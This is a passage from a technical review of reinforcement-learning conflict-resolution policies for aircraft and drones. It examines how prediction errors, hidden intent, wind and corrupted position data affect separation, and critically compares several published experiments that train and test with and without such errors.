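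When the assumed error was 10% of the largest error, near collisions (drones within 100 metres) stayed high once the real error passed 25%. An assumed error of 70% cut them from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode on average. With no real error, however, the 70% filter raised them from 0.02 to 0.08. Each test had 100 episodes, so this is a rise from two near collisions to eight, and chance may explain some of it. The margin model doesn't allow for this effect because it assumes that extra margin adds distance but never reduces safety. With about 65 drones in the air, a drone that slows down for a false alarm can presumably end up in the way of another one.

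### A turn that may or may not happen

The plan works if the intruder flies on but is wrong by a lot if the intruder makes an unannounced turn, so the miss distance doesn't spread smoothly around the planned value. In the right-angle crossing worked out earlier, a 30-degree turn towards the ownship three minutes before closest approach reduces a planned miss distance of 6 NM to 2.4 NM. To keep 5 NM despite that turn, the resolver would have to plan for about 13.7 NM, a margin of 8.7 NM.

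A margin smaller than 8.7 NM does not prevent a loss of separation in this turn, so the best choice in the margin model is either no margin or the full 8.7 NM. With a penalty of 10, covering the turn is worthwhile only if the intruder is more than 87% likely to make it. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 8.7%. A policy that decides once could therefore train on thousands of episodes in which a few intruders turn, and correctly learn that the best plan is the same 5 NM as before.

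Reacting to an intruder's turn adds much less deviation than always keeping a margin for it. If the ownship responds at once, a 9-degree turn is enough and moves it only about 3 NM sideways by the closest approach. The ownship has to do this only when the intruder actually turns, whereas the 8.7 NM margin applies to every encounter. How well reacting works depends on how soon the resolver detects the intruder's turn.

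Sometimes it's also better to wait. Katz and colleagues describe two aircraft in level flight at nearly the same altitude, with some time left before they meet. Random movements will probably carry the intruder above or below, and an early climb or descent might go the wrong way, so the best policy waits until the intruder's direction is clearer.

### Partial observability and belief

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything that affects the probabilities of what happens next. Random wind fits this model if its probabilities depend only on the state. Katz and colleagues call this kind of randomness outcome uncertainty, and ACAS X allows for it by giving the simulated intruder random accelerations while computing its table.

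Hidden intent is harder to include because two intruders can have the same position, speed and heading but different plans, so the same observation can lead to different futures. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). One workaround is to let every simulated intruder turn at random with some small probability, which treats intent as uncertainty about the outcome. But the resolver then ignores what it could infer about the intruder's plan from its earlier behaviour.

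A belief state keeps that information by assigning a probability to each hidden possibility and updating it by Bayes' rule with every observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of intruders near a storm turn towards the ownship. The radar shows a slight heading change for 90% of aircraft that are starting to turn and 5% of those that are not. After such a change, the probability of a turn rises from 20% to 82%. If the heading stays steady, the probability drops to under 3%. A resolver that tracks this probability can fly the small margin most of the time and react at the first sign of a turn.

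Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer track whether a pilot is following the advice by comparing the aircraft's vertical speed, every second, with what they would expect from a pilot who is responding and from one who is not. ACAS X then weights each action's cost in each possible state by the probability of that state, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. This shortcut, known as QMDP, never chooses an action just to gain information, such as waiting for another radar position, because the engineers computed the table as if the state were always known.

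Partial observability can arise even when the network's input includes all the traffic. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that a policy trained in a limited number of conditions faces a partially observed problem in new ones, because it can't determine which rules apply. For a conflict resolver, the hidden factor might be today's wind error or the habits of an unfamiliar airline.

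### Random errors in training or information about the errors

This report calls training with random errors uncertainty injection, and roboticists call it domain randomisation. The simulator draws new conditions, such as the mass of a robot arm or the wind, at the start of each episode. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the network then learns a value for each action that is approximately an average over all these conditions. The drawback, according to *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), is that a policy without access to the conditions has limited ability to adapt to them.

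Suppose, in the margin model, that the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 NM on half of all days and 2 NM on the other half, and that the penalty is 100. A policy that knows the day's error keeps 1.48 NM of margin on good days and 4.89 NM on bad ones. It averages 3.19 NM and loses separation in 0.44% of encounters. A policy trained only on the mixture must use one margin for all days, and the best is 4.29 NM. It flies further than necessary on good days, and it loses separation in 1.6% of encounters on bad days and 0.80% on average. The informed policy deviates less and is also safer, which supports giving policies probabilistic inputs.

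The advantage of knowing the day's error shrinks if conditions vary less or the penalty is lower. With errors of 1 and 2 NM and a penalty of 10, this knowledge lowers the expected cost by only about 2%. Wrong information can also do more harm than none. If the informed policy receives a value of 0.5 NM on a day when the error is 2 NM, it loses separation in 23% of encounters. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reports a related problem with walking robots, in which a policy with direct access to the simulator's physical settings relied on them too heavily and became brittle, so researchers restricted how much of that information it received.

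A policy with memory can also infer the conditions it is operating in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example. A number is multiplied at every step by either 1.1 or −1.1, and a controller that doesn't know which tries to keep it from growing by adding a fixed multiple of its current value. That multiple has to lie between −2.1 and −0.1 for the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 for the second, so no single choice works for both. Subtracting 21% of the value one step earlier works for both, because without control each system multiplies the number by 1.21 over two steps. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) also stresses the importance of memory in its theoretical analysis. A resolver that remembers a few past positions can detect that an intruder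 is flying slower than its flight plan predicts, which it can't do from a single position.

### Writing the margin in as a constraint

In robust optimisation, the designer sets a limit on the errors and requires separation for every error within it, instead of weighing losses against deviations. Dias and Rey (2020), in *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty*, let the east and north parts of each aircraft's velocity be wrong by up to a fixed percentage. Their program finds the smallest changes of speed and heading that keep all aircraft 5 NM apart. A setting from 0 to 4 controls how many of the four errors in a pair of aircraft the plan must withstand at full size at once.

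In the crossing example, with 8 minutes to go and errors of up to 5%, the planned miss distance must be about 7.2 NM to withstand one error and 9.2 NM to withstand a slow intruder and a fast ownship together.

Dias and Rey tested the method on random traffic converging on the centre of a circle with a 200 NM radius. Aircraft could change speed by −6% to +3% and heading by up to 30 degrees. All 100 problems with 30 aircraft had a solution without errors, but none did with full protection against errors of just 2.5%. For 20 aircraft and 5% errors, they report 93 of 100 problems without a solution in one set of results and 67 in another, for what should be the same settings, so the exact figure is unclear.

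Their abstract says that errors of about 5% can be handled with little effect on deviations. This is hard to reconcile with their results for 10 aircraft, where the deviation score rose from 0.00022 to 0.053 under full protection. The score sums squared changes, so this corresponds to manoeuvres roughly 15 times as large. Part of the reason is that the plan is fixed at the start, when the aircraft are about 24 minutes from the centre. A 5% speed error held for that long puts each aircraft about 10 NM ahead of or behind its planned position.

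The constraint does have an advantage over a penalty, because the program reports when no safe plan exists. A learned policy always produces an action, and that action doesn't show whether the policy treated the loss of separation as avoidable. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) combines robust optimisation with hidden states by bounding probabilities rather than errors. In its collision avoidance example, the pilot responds with a probability between 70% and 90%, and the method looks for a policy that works across the whole range.

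### What the margin model leaves out

The margin model's results depend on its assumption that errors are normally distributed. If a simulator instead draws errors evenly from a limited range with the same standard deviation of 1 NM, no error exceeds 1.73 NM in either direction. With a penalty of 10, the best policy then keeps a margin of 1.73 NM, close to the previous 1.66 NM, and never loses separation when tested on the same error distribution. With normally distributed errors, the same 1.73 NM margin would lose separation in about 4% of encounters. A policy that never loses separation in training may therefore only show that the simulator excluded large errors.

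The larger omission is that the 50% loss rate for the policy trained without errors does not account for replanning. If the ownship in the crossing can still correct its course until two minutes before closest approach, its margin against an intruder flying 10 knots slow only has to cover about a quarter of a nautical mile. The 50% figure is therefore far too pessimistic for wind and speed errors that build up gradually.

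A policy trained without errors may learn little about correcting a manoeuvre that falls short. Suppose it planned a separation of 5.1 NM, but two minutes before closest approach the aircraft are heading for 4.8 NM. A good policy rarely reaches that situation in error-free training, because its earlier manoeuvres always produce the separation it planned. It meets such situations mostly early in training, when its actions are still almost random.

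## Experiments that train and test under the same errors

If the training simulator contains errors, a policy's manoeuvres sometimes fall short during training, and the policy can learn to leave more room or correct sooner. Two research groups tried this on en route traffic between 2019 and 2022, and each tested its policies under the same kinds of error used in training. Newer networks would probably score better than the small ones they used, but the two experiments differ enough that comparing them shows which design choices affect how serious the errors look.

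### A detour planned once

Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, trained a network to plan one detour for one aircraft, the ownship. No other aircraft manoeuvres. The simulated airspace is a circle with a radius of 50 NM that holds 2 to 15 aircraft, all cruising at 400 knots. The ownship's route runs straight across the circle. If it stays on that route, an intruder will come within 5 NM of it 4 to 8 minutes after the start. The other aircraft would pass safely, but a badly chosen detour can bring the ownship too close to them.

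In a detour, the ownship leaves its route at one turning point, flies to a second (the return point), and then heads for its original exit point from the circle. The network searches for the return point by shifting a candidate point up to 5 NM at a time, for at most ten shifts, until the simulator rates the detour as acceptable. The program repeats the search for first turns at different times, 30 seconds apart, and keeps the detour with the highest reward estimated by a second network.

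The simulator then adds the error. If the ownship should fly a distance *a* before its first turn, it actually turns at *a* plus a random amount from a normal distribution with spread σ·*a*. The return point moves in both directions by random amounts with spread σ·*b*, where *b* is the length of the leg between the two turning points. The error level σ is 0, 2, 5 or 10%. Pham and colleagues call σ·*a* and σ·*b* variances, but they are distances, so they are presumably meant as standard deviations.

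If an aircraft should turn after two minutes and then fly 20 NM to its return point, a σ of 10% typically makes the first turn about 12 seconds early or late and puts the return point off by 2 NM in each direction. At 2%, the errors are about 2 seconds and 0.4 NM. Paielli and Erzberger give a typical error of 0.25 NM per minute for an airliner in cruise, which is just under 4% of the distance flown at 400 knots. So realistic errors for one aircraft probably lie between the 2% and 5% levels, and the 10% level is a severe test.

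Pham and colleagues list inaccurate trajectory prediction, measurement errors and weather among the causes of uncertainty. In their simulator, however, all of these act through the ownship's two turning points. The intruder and the surrounding traffic fly exactly as predicted, so the intruder never flies 10 knots slower than predicted or turns without warning.

### How the success rate falls

Pham and colleagues tested the network on unseen scenarios from 24 combinations of conflict angle and time to closest approach. The table gives the approximate share of conflicts the network resolved.

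| Aircraft in the airspace | No error | σ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 91% |
| 15 | 98% | 81% |

Going from 2 to 15 aircraft lowers the success rate by one percentage point without errors and by ten points with them, so error and traffic seem to make each other worse. The pattern is simpler for failures, which roughly double with the extra aircraft, from 1% to 2% without errors and from 9% to 19% with them. The errors multiply failures by about nine at either traffic level. These ratios are rough because the published figures are rounded.

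Smaller errors already made the results less consistent. With two aircraft, an error of 2% increased the variance of the network's scores 2.8 times and an error of 10% increased it 5 times, so more than a third of the total increase had already occurred at 2%. One would expect this from a network that plans close to the 5 NM limit, where a slight shift can make a safe detour unsafe.

Pham and colleagues count a conflict as resolved if the detour earns more than 40 points out of 100. A detour earns a penalty if it leaves any aircraft within 5 NM of the ownship. Otherwise it earns up to 100 points, losing more the further its turning points lie from where the original conflict would have happened. A safe detour that starts early can therefore count as a failure, so the success rates in the table may understate how often the aircraft stayed apart. The scoring also discourages early first turns,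 even though they keep the error small.

The search procedure may add to the problem. According to the paper, the search stops as soon as the detour is acceptable without error, and the simulator adds the random error afterwards. The search can therefore end on a detour that barely clears 5 NM before the error is added, and the network cannot then widen it. The network can still learn to take bigger steps when errors are large, but the stopping rule does not require any margin.

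The network receives the error size σ as the first number in its input, so presumably one network learned to handle all four levels. Like the informed policy in the margin model, it is given the correct σ in every test. A resolver in operation would have to estimate σ, and Pham and colleagues do not test the network with a wrong value.

They explain the harm from combined traffic and error geometrically. As the airspace fills up, the region of safe return points breaks into small patches, and a random shift is more likely to push the return point out of its patch. In the examples they plot, the network always turned right. They regard this as a good but not the best solution, and a network that ignores left turns has fewer patches to choose from.

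A journal version of this work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic* (2022), reports success rates in dense traffic of at least 95% under low uncertainty and at least 87% under medium uncertainty. Its abstract does not define these levels, but the rates fit the earlier results if low means 2% and medium means 5%. Linear interpolation between the earlier 98% and 81% for 15 aircraft gives about 95% at the 2% level and 90% at the 5% level. The abstract describes high uncertainty in dense traffic as a challenge for any learning model but gives no success rate for it. The nearest figure is the 81% from 2019. Even under medium uncertainty, up to about one conflict in eight ends without an acceptable detour, at an error size that a pair of real aircraft could plausibly have.

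### Ten aircraft that replan every five seconds

In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022), all ten aircraft manoeuvre, and the network gives each one a new instruction every 5 seconds, so it can respond to an error soon after it appears. An instruction can change the heading by up to 22.5 degrees and the speed by up to about 33 knots, within a range of 400 to 500 knots. The simulator carries out each instruction instantly. Badea and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and say they wanted to find the most that the method could achieve.

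For each aircraft, the network receives its airspeed, its preferred speed and the direction to its destination. It also receives the position and relative heading of the two nearest aircraft, their current distance, and their expected distance a few steps later. Each intrusion (a loss of separation) subtracts 10 points from the reward, while leaving the direct route or the preferred speed subtracts much less. Every aircraft receives the sum of all the aircraft's rewards, which discourages it from solving its own conflict in a way that makes things worse for another.

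This reward does not depend on distance beyond 5 NM, so the network has no incentive to keep a margin when there are no errors. Consistent with this, most intrusions in the 500 error-free test episodes were slight, with the aircraft still 4 to 5 NM apart.

The simulator can add three errors:

- Position: at each step, the reported position of a neighbouring aircraft may be off by up to 500 metres in any direction.
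- Wind: each episode has one uniform wind from a random direction, with a speed of up to 30 metres per second (58 knots).
- Delay: an aircraft may take up to 3 seconds to start following an instruction.

Badea and colleagues trained a separate network with the errors named in each row of the following table. The percentage is the chance that a position error or a delay occurs at each step. Their description suggests that the simulator chose a wind for every episode in both wind rows.

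| Errors in training and testing | Intrusions per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 248.07 |
| Wind, and position error at 50% | 0.48 | 248.85 |
| Wind, and position error at 100% | 0.79 | 250.76 |
| Delay at 50% | 0.78 | 248.39 |
| Delay at 100% | 0.83 | 243.86 |

The worst row has 60% more intrusions than the error-free row, a large rise for such small errors. A position error of 500 metres is about 5% of the required minimum separation, and a 3-second delay before a 22.5-degree turn moves an aircraft sideways by only 0.14 NM. But in most of the error-free intrusions, separation fell short of the minimum by less than a mile, so the policy was already flying aircraft close to the limit, where small displacements are enough to cause more intrusions.

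Episodes with constant delays were also about 20 seconds shorter. Badea and colleagues attribute this to aircraft flying directly toward their destination for longer before each avoiding turn takes effect.

### From intrusions per episode to an operational rate

Badea and colleagues conclude that even with errors, the average stays below one intrusion per episode. An episode lasts about 248 steps, or 21 minutes, and the airspace never holds more than ten aircraft. At 0.52 intrusions per episode, two aircraft lose separation about once every 40 minutes, and at 0.83, about once every 24 minutes, and no control centre would accept either rate.

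The paper hypothesises that the policy will do better than aircraft that fly straight to their destinations, but it reports no results for such aircraft. Their conflict rate can be roughly estimated from the size of the airspace. The paper gives its area as 125 to 250 square NM, which is at most about 16 NM across, yet an aircraft at 450 knots covers about 155 NM in 248 steps. The airspace was presumably 125 to 250 NM along each side. In a square of that size, ten aircraft flying straight between random points would have one or two conflicts per episode. If that is right, the policy without errors prevented somewhere between half and three-quarters of the intrusions.

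The definition of an intrusion is also ambiguous. Badea and colleagues record one "every time" two aircraft are less than 5 NM apart, which could mean once per event or once per 5-second step. If they counted steps, the number of separate intrusions and their true rate were lower than the table suggests.

### The drop from 0.52 to 0.48

The network trained with wind and occasional position errors had fewer intrusions than the one trained without errors, which surprised Badea and colleagues. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 episodes, so the totals were 48 intrusions and 52. If intrusions are independent events, the totals for two equally good policies would typically differ by about 10, so chance could explain the drop.

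The rise from 52 to 79 is more than twice that typical difference, and the two rows with delays are similarly high, so these errors probably did harm. The amount of harm is less certain, because training also varies from run to run. When Badea and colleagues let the network use a second altitude level, intrusions rose to 0.88 even without errors, although the network barely used the new level. That increase is larger than any the errors caused.

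One of their three possible explanations for the drop is that errors at half of the steps are too rare to matter, which is consistent with chance.

The second explanation is that a network which sometimes receives a neighbour's position as closer than it is will react earlier. This could work, because a little extra room would have prevented many of the slight intrusions. Errors at every step should then have caused even earlier reactions, but intrusions rose in that condition. Frequent errors may do more harm than the earlier reactions can offset. Comparing typical passing distances in each condition would help to settle this, but the paper shows them only for the error-free network.

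As a third explanation, Badea and colleagues suggest that position errors make two aircraft that meet head-on each appear slightly to one side of the other, which makes it easier to decide which way to turn. This is hard to reconcile with their report that the error-free policy strongly prefers left turns. All aircraft share that policy, so two that meet head-on both turn left and move apart, and position errors would not improve on that. The simulator shifts each reported position independently, so if the aircraft did choose sides by the shifted positions, their choices would be compatible only about half the time.

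### Why the uniform wind was a mild test

Wind never appeared without position errors in these experiments, so the table cannot show the effect of wind alone. If both wind rows had the same winds, though, the difference between 0.48 and 0.79 must come from the position errors or from chance. The wind probably did little harm, since the first wind row is no worse than the row without errors.

The geometry suggests the same, because a uniform wind cancels out as long as aircraft hold their headings. In this simulator, each aircraft holds its heading for 5 seconds between instructions.

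The wind can still have an indirect effect by blowing aircraft off their direct lines, so that they have to steer back towards their destinations. In the strongest crosswind, an aircraft that points at a destination 50 NM away drifts about 1 NM in a minute, which changes the direction to the destination by about 1 degree. Turning by that amount changes its velocity relative to other traffic by around 9 knots. The network receives new positions every 5 seconds, which is often enough to allow for such a slow change.

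Badea and colleagues simulated neither wind that varies from place to place nor aircraft that hold their tracks, so their results provide little evidence about whether a learned resolver can cope with an inaccurate wind forecast.

### Results that depend on training for the test

Each row of the error table gives results for a network trained and tested under the same errors. Badea and colleagues do not report results with delays for MVP or for the network trained without errors. The increase from 0.52 to 0.83 could therefore come from harder traffic or from a worse policy, and it is unknown whether training with delays helped.

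Badea and colleagues also found that a mismatch between training and testing can matter a lot. When they took the network trained on ten aircraft without errors and ran it with twenty, intrusions rose 14-fold, from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode, although twenty aircraft form only about four times as many pairs as ten. A network trained on twenty aircraft had 1.48 intrusions per episode. That network could also use the second altitude level, but it resolved conflicts mainly with turns and speed changes.

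Part of the jump to 7.22 may come from the network's input, which covers only the two nearest aircraft, a limit that matters more in dense traffic. But most of the gap between 7.22 and 1.48 is probably due to training, and that gap is far larger than any difference in the error table. Someone who saw only the matched results, 0.52 for ten aircraft and 1.48 for twenty, would conclude that the method handles heavy traffic fairly well and would not know that a particular trained network can fail badly when the traffic doubles.

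Pham and colleagues avoid some of this because they trained their network on every traffic level and every size of error in the test. However, their results hold only inside that range. Their 81% applies to normally distributed errors with σ up to 10% and to an intruder that flies exactly as predicted.

The two designs also differ in how much the policy can correct for errors. Pham and colleagues' ownship commits to a whole detour and never revises it, so the error affects the result in full. In Badea and colleagues' simulator, the network replans every 5 seconds and manoeuvres happen instantly, which is much faster than any controller and pilot can respond. A resolver that advised controllers would fall in between, perhaps giving a new instruction every few minutes. Neither experiment covers that case, and the effect of errors there could be closer to either result.

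### Recent tests with drones

More recent experiments have trained drones with faulty position reports or unpredictable pilots. Drone conflicts last seconds and span hundreds of metres, so the results do not transfer directly to airliners in cruise, but they show whether training with errors can work at all.

The 2026 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* addresses unknown intent by training an agile drone to avoid simulated small crewed aircraft whose pilots fly by sight and behave partly at random. Its abstract reports that the trained drone avoids collisions and responds well to sudden intrusions. But the abstract gives no number of encounters and no comparison with a drone trained against predictable aircraft, so readers cannot tell from it how much the random behaviour in training contributed. Avoiding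 a collision is also a weaker result than keeping a required separation.

Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, trained one policy with random errors in the other drones' observed positions and another without them. The two policies lost separation about equally often, and both did so less often than MVP. Training with these position errors therefore seems to have added little.

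*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) reached a different result with larger errors. It trains delivery drones in BlueSky with satellite positions that can be wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis, speeds by up to 2 metres per second and headings by up to 5 degrees. A near collision means two drones coming within 100 metres of each other, so the position error along each axis can reach 60% of the distance the drones must keep. In Badea and colleagues' experiment, it was about 5%.

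Each drone detects others within 500 metres. Two drones flying head-on at their cruising speed of 20 metres per second close from 500 to 100 metres in only 10 seconds. The reward includes a penalty that starts at 500 metres and grows as drones get closer, so these policies, unlike those that Badea and colleagues trained, have an incentive to keep more than the minimum distance even when the data are exact.

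Training raised the level of corruption (*R* in the paper) in steps from 0 to 0.5. The resulting policy kept near collisions close to zero up to an *R* of about 0.35 and then got gradually worse. Its decline therefore began within the range covered in training. A comparison policy trained on exact data deteriorated sharply as corruption increased.

This result may differ from Vlaskin and colleagues' because the errors differ in kind as well as size. Random position errors partly average out over successive reports, so even a policy trained on exact data can respond sensibly over the whole sequence. The 2026 experiment also covers spoofing, the deliberate transmission of false satellite signals. A spoofed position can stay wrong in the same direction for as long as the signal lasts, so a policy that replans every second keeps correcting towards the wrong place.

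## Experiments that train without errors and test with them

Three groups trained a drone or air taxi policy without errors and then tested it, unchanged, with errors. Each group also tested a policy trained with the errors. One group found almost no difference between the two policies. In the other two groups' tests, the policy trained with errors had about a third as many dangerous encounters as the one trained without them.

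### Position noise that made little difference

Vlaskin and colleagues started from the known problem that aircraft using MVP lose separation more often when satellite positioning has errors. Researchers at Delft had already examined this for drones. One of their studies, *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, 2024), tested MVP and a family of rules that avoid any velocity leading to a conflict. Both kinds of rule calculate the manoeuvre directly from the measured positions, so a position error also changes the manoeuvre.

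The learned policy sets a drone's speed and heading from its own state and the states of the other drones. Versions trained with and without Gaussian position noise had similar numbers of losses of separation. The abstract doesn't give these numbers or the size of the noise, so a small benefit from training with noise is still possible.

Both policies lost separation less often than MVP, which Vlaskin and colleagues interpret as better robustness to noise. This result doesn't quite show robustness, because a resolver that beats MVP on exact positions would probably also beat it on noisy ones, even if the noise hurt both equally. Showing robustness requires comparing how much worse each resolver gets when noise is added.

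Noise in training may have mattered so little because both policies prefer to change speed and stay on course, so at a crossing the main choice is whether to pass first or second. Suppose the true miss distance is equally likely to take any value up to the required minimum on either side. If the noise in the measured miss distance has a standard deviation of 10% of that minimum, a drone misjudges which side the other will pass on in about 4% of conflicts. At 60% of the minimum, it does so in 23%. Even a policy trained on exact positions would therefore usually make the right choice when the noise is small.

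### A threefold reduction in urban traffic

Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, found a much larger benefit. They studied a ground-based service that resolves conflicts between drones and air taxis over a city. Every aircraft under its control uses the same transformer network, which can account for a varying number of neighbours.

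The simulator can disturb the network's information with noisy positions, lost communication and faulty sensors. Some aircraft also don't cooperate, so the service can't resolve a conflict by instructing them. Fremond and colleagues trained several versions of the network under different disturbances and compared them with a baseline trained in ideal conditions. The most resilient version had trained under several disturbances at once. In traffic with non-cooperative aircraft, it had a third as many critical safety violations as the baseline.

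A threefold reduction is large, but how much it matters in practice depends on the starting rate. A fall from 30% to 10% of flights would leave the service unusable, while a fall from three in a million to one in a million might not matter much. The threefold figure also comes from the best of several versions, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate the benefit a little.

The resilient version remained robust in mixed traffic where the non-cooperative aircraft had static intent, presumably meaning that they kept to one plan. It was modestly vulnerable when all the traffic was non-cooperative and had dynamic intent, meaning that plans changed during the flight. The second case has both a larger share of non-cooperative aircraft and changing plans, so the vulnerability could come from having fewer aircraft to instruct, from the changing plans, or from both.

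Fremond and colleagues also added airliners and light aircraft to the drone traffic. They conclude that mixing these aircraft is still hazardous if the ground service looks only a short time ahead. In 30 seconds, a light aircraft at 100 knots covers about 1,500 metres and a drone at 20 metres per second only 600, so the drone has little chance to get out of the way after a late warning, and training with errors does not give it more time to react.

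### From exact data to almost fully corrupted data

Neither abstract shows how the error-trained policy performs without errors. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) also tested this case in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*. In their delivery-drone experiment, false satellite data can shift a position by up to 60 metres along each axis, and a near collision means coming within 100 metres.

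In the first phase of training, a policy learns from exact data. The program then freezes a copy of the policy, including its critic, which estimates the total reward to expect from any situation. In the second phase, the policy keeps learning, but each second, with probability *R*, the program shifts every number a drone observes by the full permitted amount, in whichever direction lowers the frozen critic's estimate. The reward still depends on the drones' true positions.

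Zongo and colleagues flew both policies through 100 episodes at each level of corruption. The approximate numbers of near collisions per episode were:

| Policy | Exact data | *R* = 0.35 | *R* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact data | near 0 | rising steeply | 18 |
| Trained on corrupted data | near 0 | near 0 | 5 |

Training on exact data did almost no harm until about a quarter of the policy's observations were false. The policy trained with errors was not visibly less safe on exact data, although 100 episodes are too few to reveal a small difference. Its training stopped at *R* = 0.5, so its 5 near collisions at *R* = 0.95 also come from testing outside its training conditions.

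The training penalises the policy for choosing different actions on true and false versions of the same situation. To preserve performance on exact data, it also penalises the policy for departing from the frozen policy on that data. Without this second penalty, near collisions were frequent even at *R* = 0. With only the second penalty, the policy did well at low corruption but got much worse above about 0.5. So adding errors to the simulator doesn't reliably produce a better policy, and the result also depends on how the training uses them.

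Two features of the errors make the comparison harder to interpret. First, errors that lower the critic's estimate usually make other drones look closer or more threatening than they are, because the critic mostly predicts penalties for closeness. The drones therefore probably respond to false alarms more than they miss real danger. In their test of an input filter, Zongo and Wei instead made danger look further away. Second, the critic comes from the policy trained on exact data. If the tests use it as the training does, the errors are tailored to that policy's weaknesses, which would exaggerate its disadvantage.

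### Why the results differ

The direction of the errors probably explains much of the disagreement, because Gaussian noise partly averages out over successive reports. If the noise is independent and a drone could average ten reports, the 23% chance of misjudging the passing side would fall to about 8%. In Zongo and colleagues' simulator, the false data always have the maximum error, in a direction chosen to cause harm. That direction probably often stays the same for several seconds while two drones approach each other, so averaging and frequent decisions help much less.

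Zongo and colleagues' simulator randomly corrupts the data or leaves it intact each second, independently of the other seconds. A real spoofing attack can capture a receiver and then gradually move its reported position away from the truth, so that the motion still looks plausible. The researchers do not simulate such an attack, and they expect their training to help less as attacks become more persistent.

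In Fremond and colleagues' experiments, a communication failure can remove a drone from the traffic data the policy receives, which is a different problem from displacing the drone by a few metres. A policy trained only on complete traffic has never had to act with aircraft missing, so it has more to learn from training with errors. The non-cooperative aircraft give it still more to learn if the baseline learned to expect every other aircraft to give way too.

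The groups also counted different events. Vlaskin and colleagues counted all losses of separation, whereas the other two counted more severe events, which the same improvement in distance can reduce by a larger factor. For example, if miss distances are normally distributed and training with errors raises their mean from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations above the separation minimum, losses of separation fall from 15.9% to 6.7%, a factor of 2.4. Events one standard deviation more severe fall from 2.3% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.7.

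Traffic density is a weaker explanation. Denser traffic leaves less room for mistakes, but this is true for both policies. In Pham and colleagues' detour experiment, the errors led to about nine times as many failures, whether there were two aircraft or fifteen. None of the three experiments isolates the effect of density.

Restricting aircraft to speed changes doesn't remove the problem either, because Zongo and colleagues' drones could only change speed and still got into serious trouble. Their results apply only partly to airliners, which take much longer to gain separation this way. A drone that brakes as hard as their simulator allows slows from 20 to 7.5 metres per second in about five seconds, and after ten seconds it is 100 metres behind schedule, which is the full near-collision distance. An airliner needs about 15 minutes to gain 5 NM from a 20-knot speed change, so it would have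 to commit to the change while its prediction is still poor.

### How far this carries over to wind and speed error

All three groups mainly varied the observations the resolver receives, whereas wind and speed error change the paths the aircraft fly. Zongo and colleagues include a wind term in their equations of motion, but their tests vary only how corrupted the observations are. The results therefore apply to wind only by analogy.

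For a single prediction, an error in the reported speed and an unexpected speed change have similar effects. In the right-angle crossing worked out earlier, a reported speed that is 10 knots wrong shifts the predicted miss distance by 0.94 NM over 8 minutes. If the report is correct but the intruder slows by 10 knots just afterwards, the true miss distance shifts by the same amount. In both cases, the resolver needs a margin or a later correction.

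The two cases differ at the next report, which contains a new error in the first case and the correct new speed in the second. A policy that decides every few seconds should therefore handle a steady speed error better than reporting noise of the same size. The opposite may be true for a policy that gives one instruction every few minutes, because position noise adds a roughly constant error to the miss distance, while the effect of an unforeseen wind keeps growing.

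Among these experiments, only Fremond and colleagues' dynamic intent is a good equivalent of an unannounced turn. Position noise doesn't teach a policy that an intruder may leave its path, because the noisy reports still scatter around the intruder's expected path.

### Fixed policies tested in wind or against sudden manoeuvres

No known study has trained a separation policy without wind or speed error and then tested it with either. For changing intent, Fremond and colleagues' test comes closest to this design. Recent air traffic research still often omits these errors. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) lists wind and weather-related route changes among its omissions. Carvell and colleagues generate their training and test scenarios by the same random process, so the test conditions match those in training. Badea and colleagues simulated wind,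 but they ran each error test on a network trained under the same errors.

The closest wind experiments, in *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions*, test a single quadcopter following set paths in a simulator, with and without wind. Training with random wind made the controller more robust in wind but less efficient in still air. The margin model predicts the same pattern for a cautious conflict resolver, although keeping a quadcopter on its path in gusts is a different problem from resolving a conflict between two airliners whose predicted crossing times are wrong.

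*Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a useful test design for sudden manoeuvres. A trained drone chases an intruder that either follows randomly chosen commands or is steered by a person, neither of which the drone encountered in training. Separate tests add gusts that the drone isn't told about. However, the pursuer succeeds by getting close, so even a good result would be weak evidence of an ability to keep distance.

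*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based UAV Pathfinding for Obstacle Avoidance in Stochastic Environment* (2023) tests a trained policy for several drones that share observations by radio. In one scenario, the success rate stayed above 72% when less than 10% of messages were lost and sensor errors were within 5%. The paper calls this robust enough for practical deployment, which is optimistic when up to 28% of missions might fail. Real drones also reached their goals in a wind of about 6 metres per second. This is encouraging, but the experiments did not include a policy trained with errors for comparison.

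### A two-by-two test for wind, speed error and sudden turns

To fill the gap, researchers would train two policies that differ only in whether the simulator contained errors, and fly both with and without them:

| | Flown without errors | Flown with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without errors | Performance in its own simulator | Performance when the errors are new |
| Trained with errors | Cost of caution on easy days | Performance when the errors are familiar |

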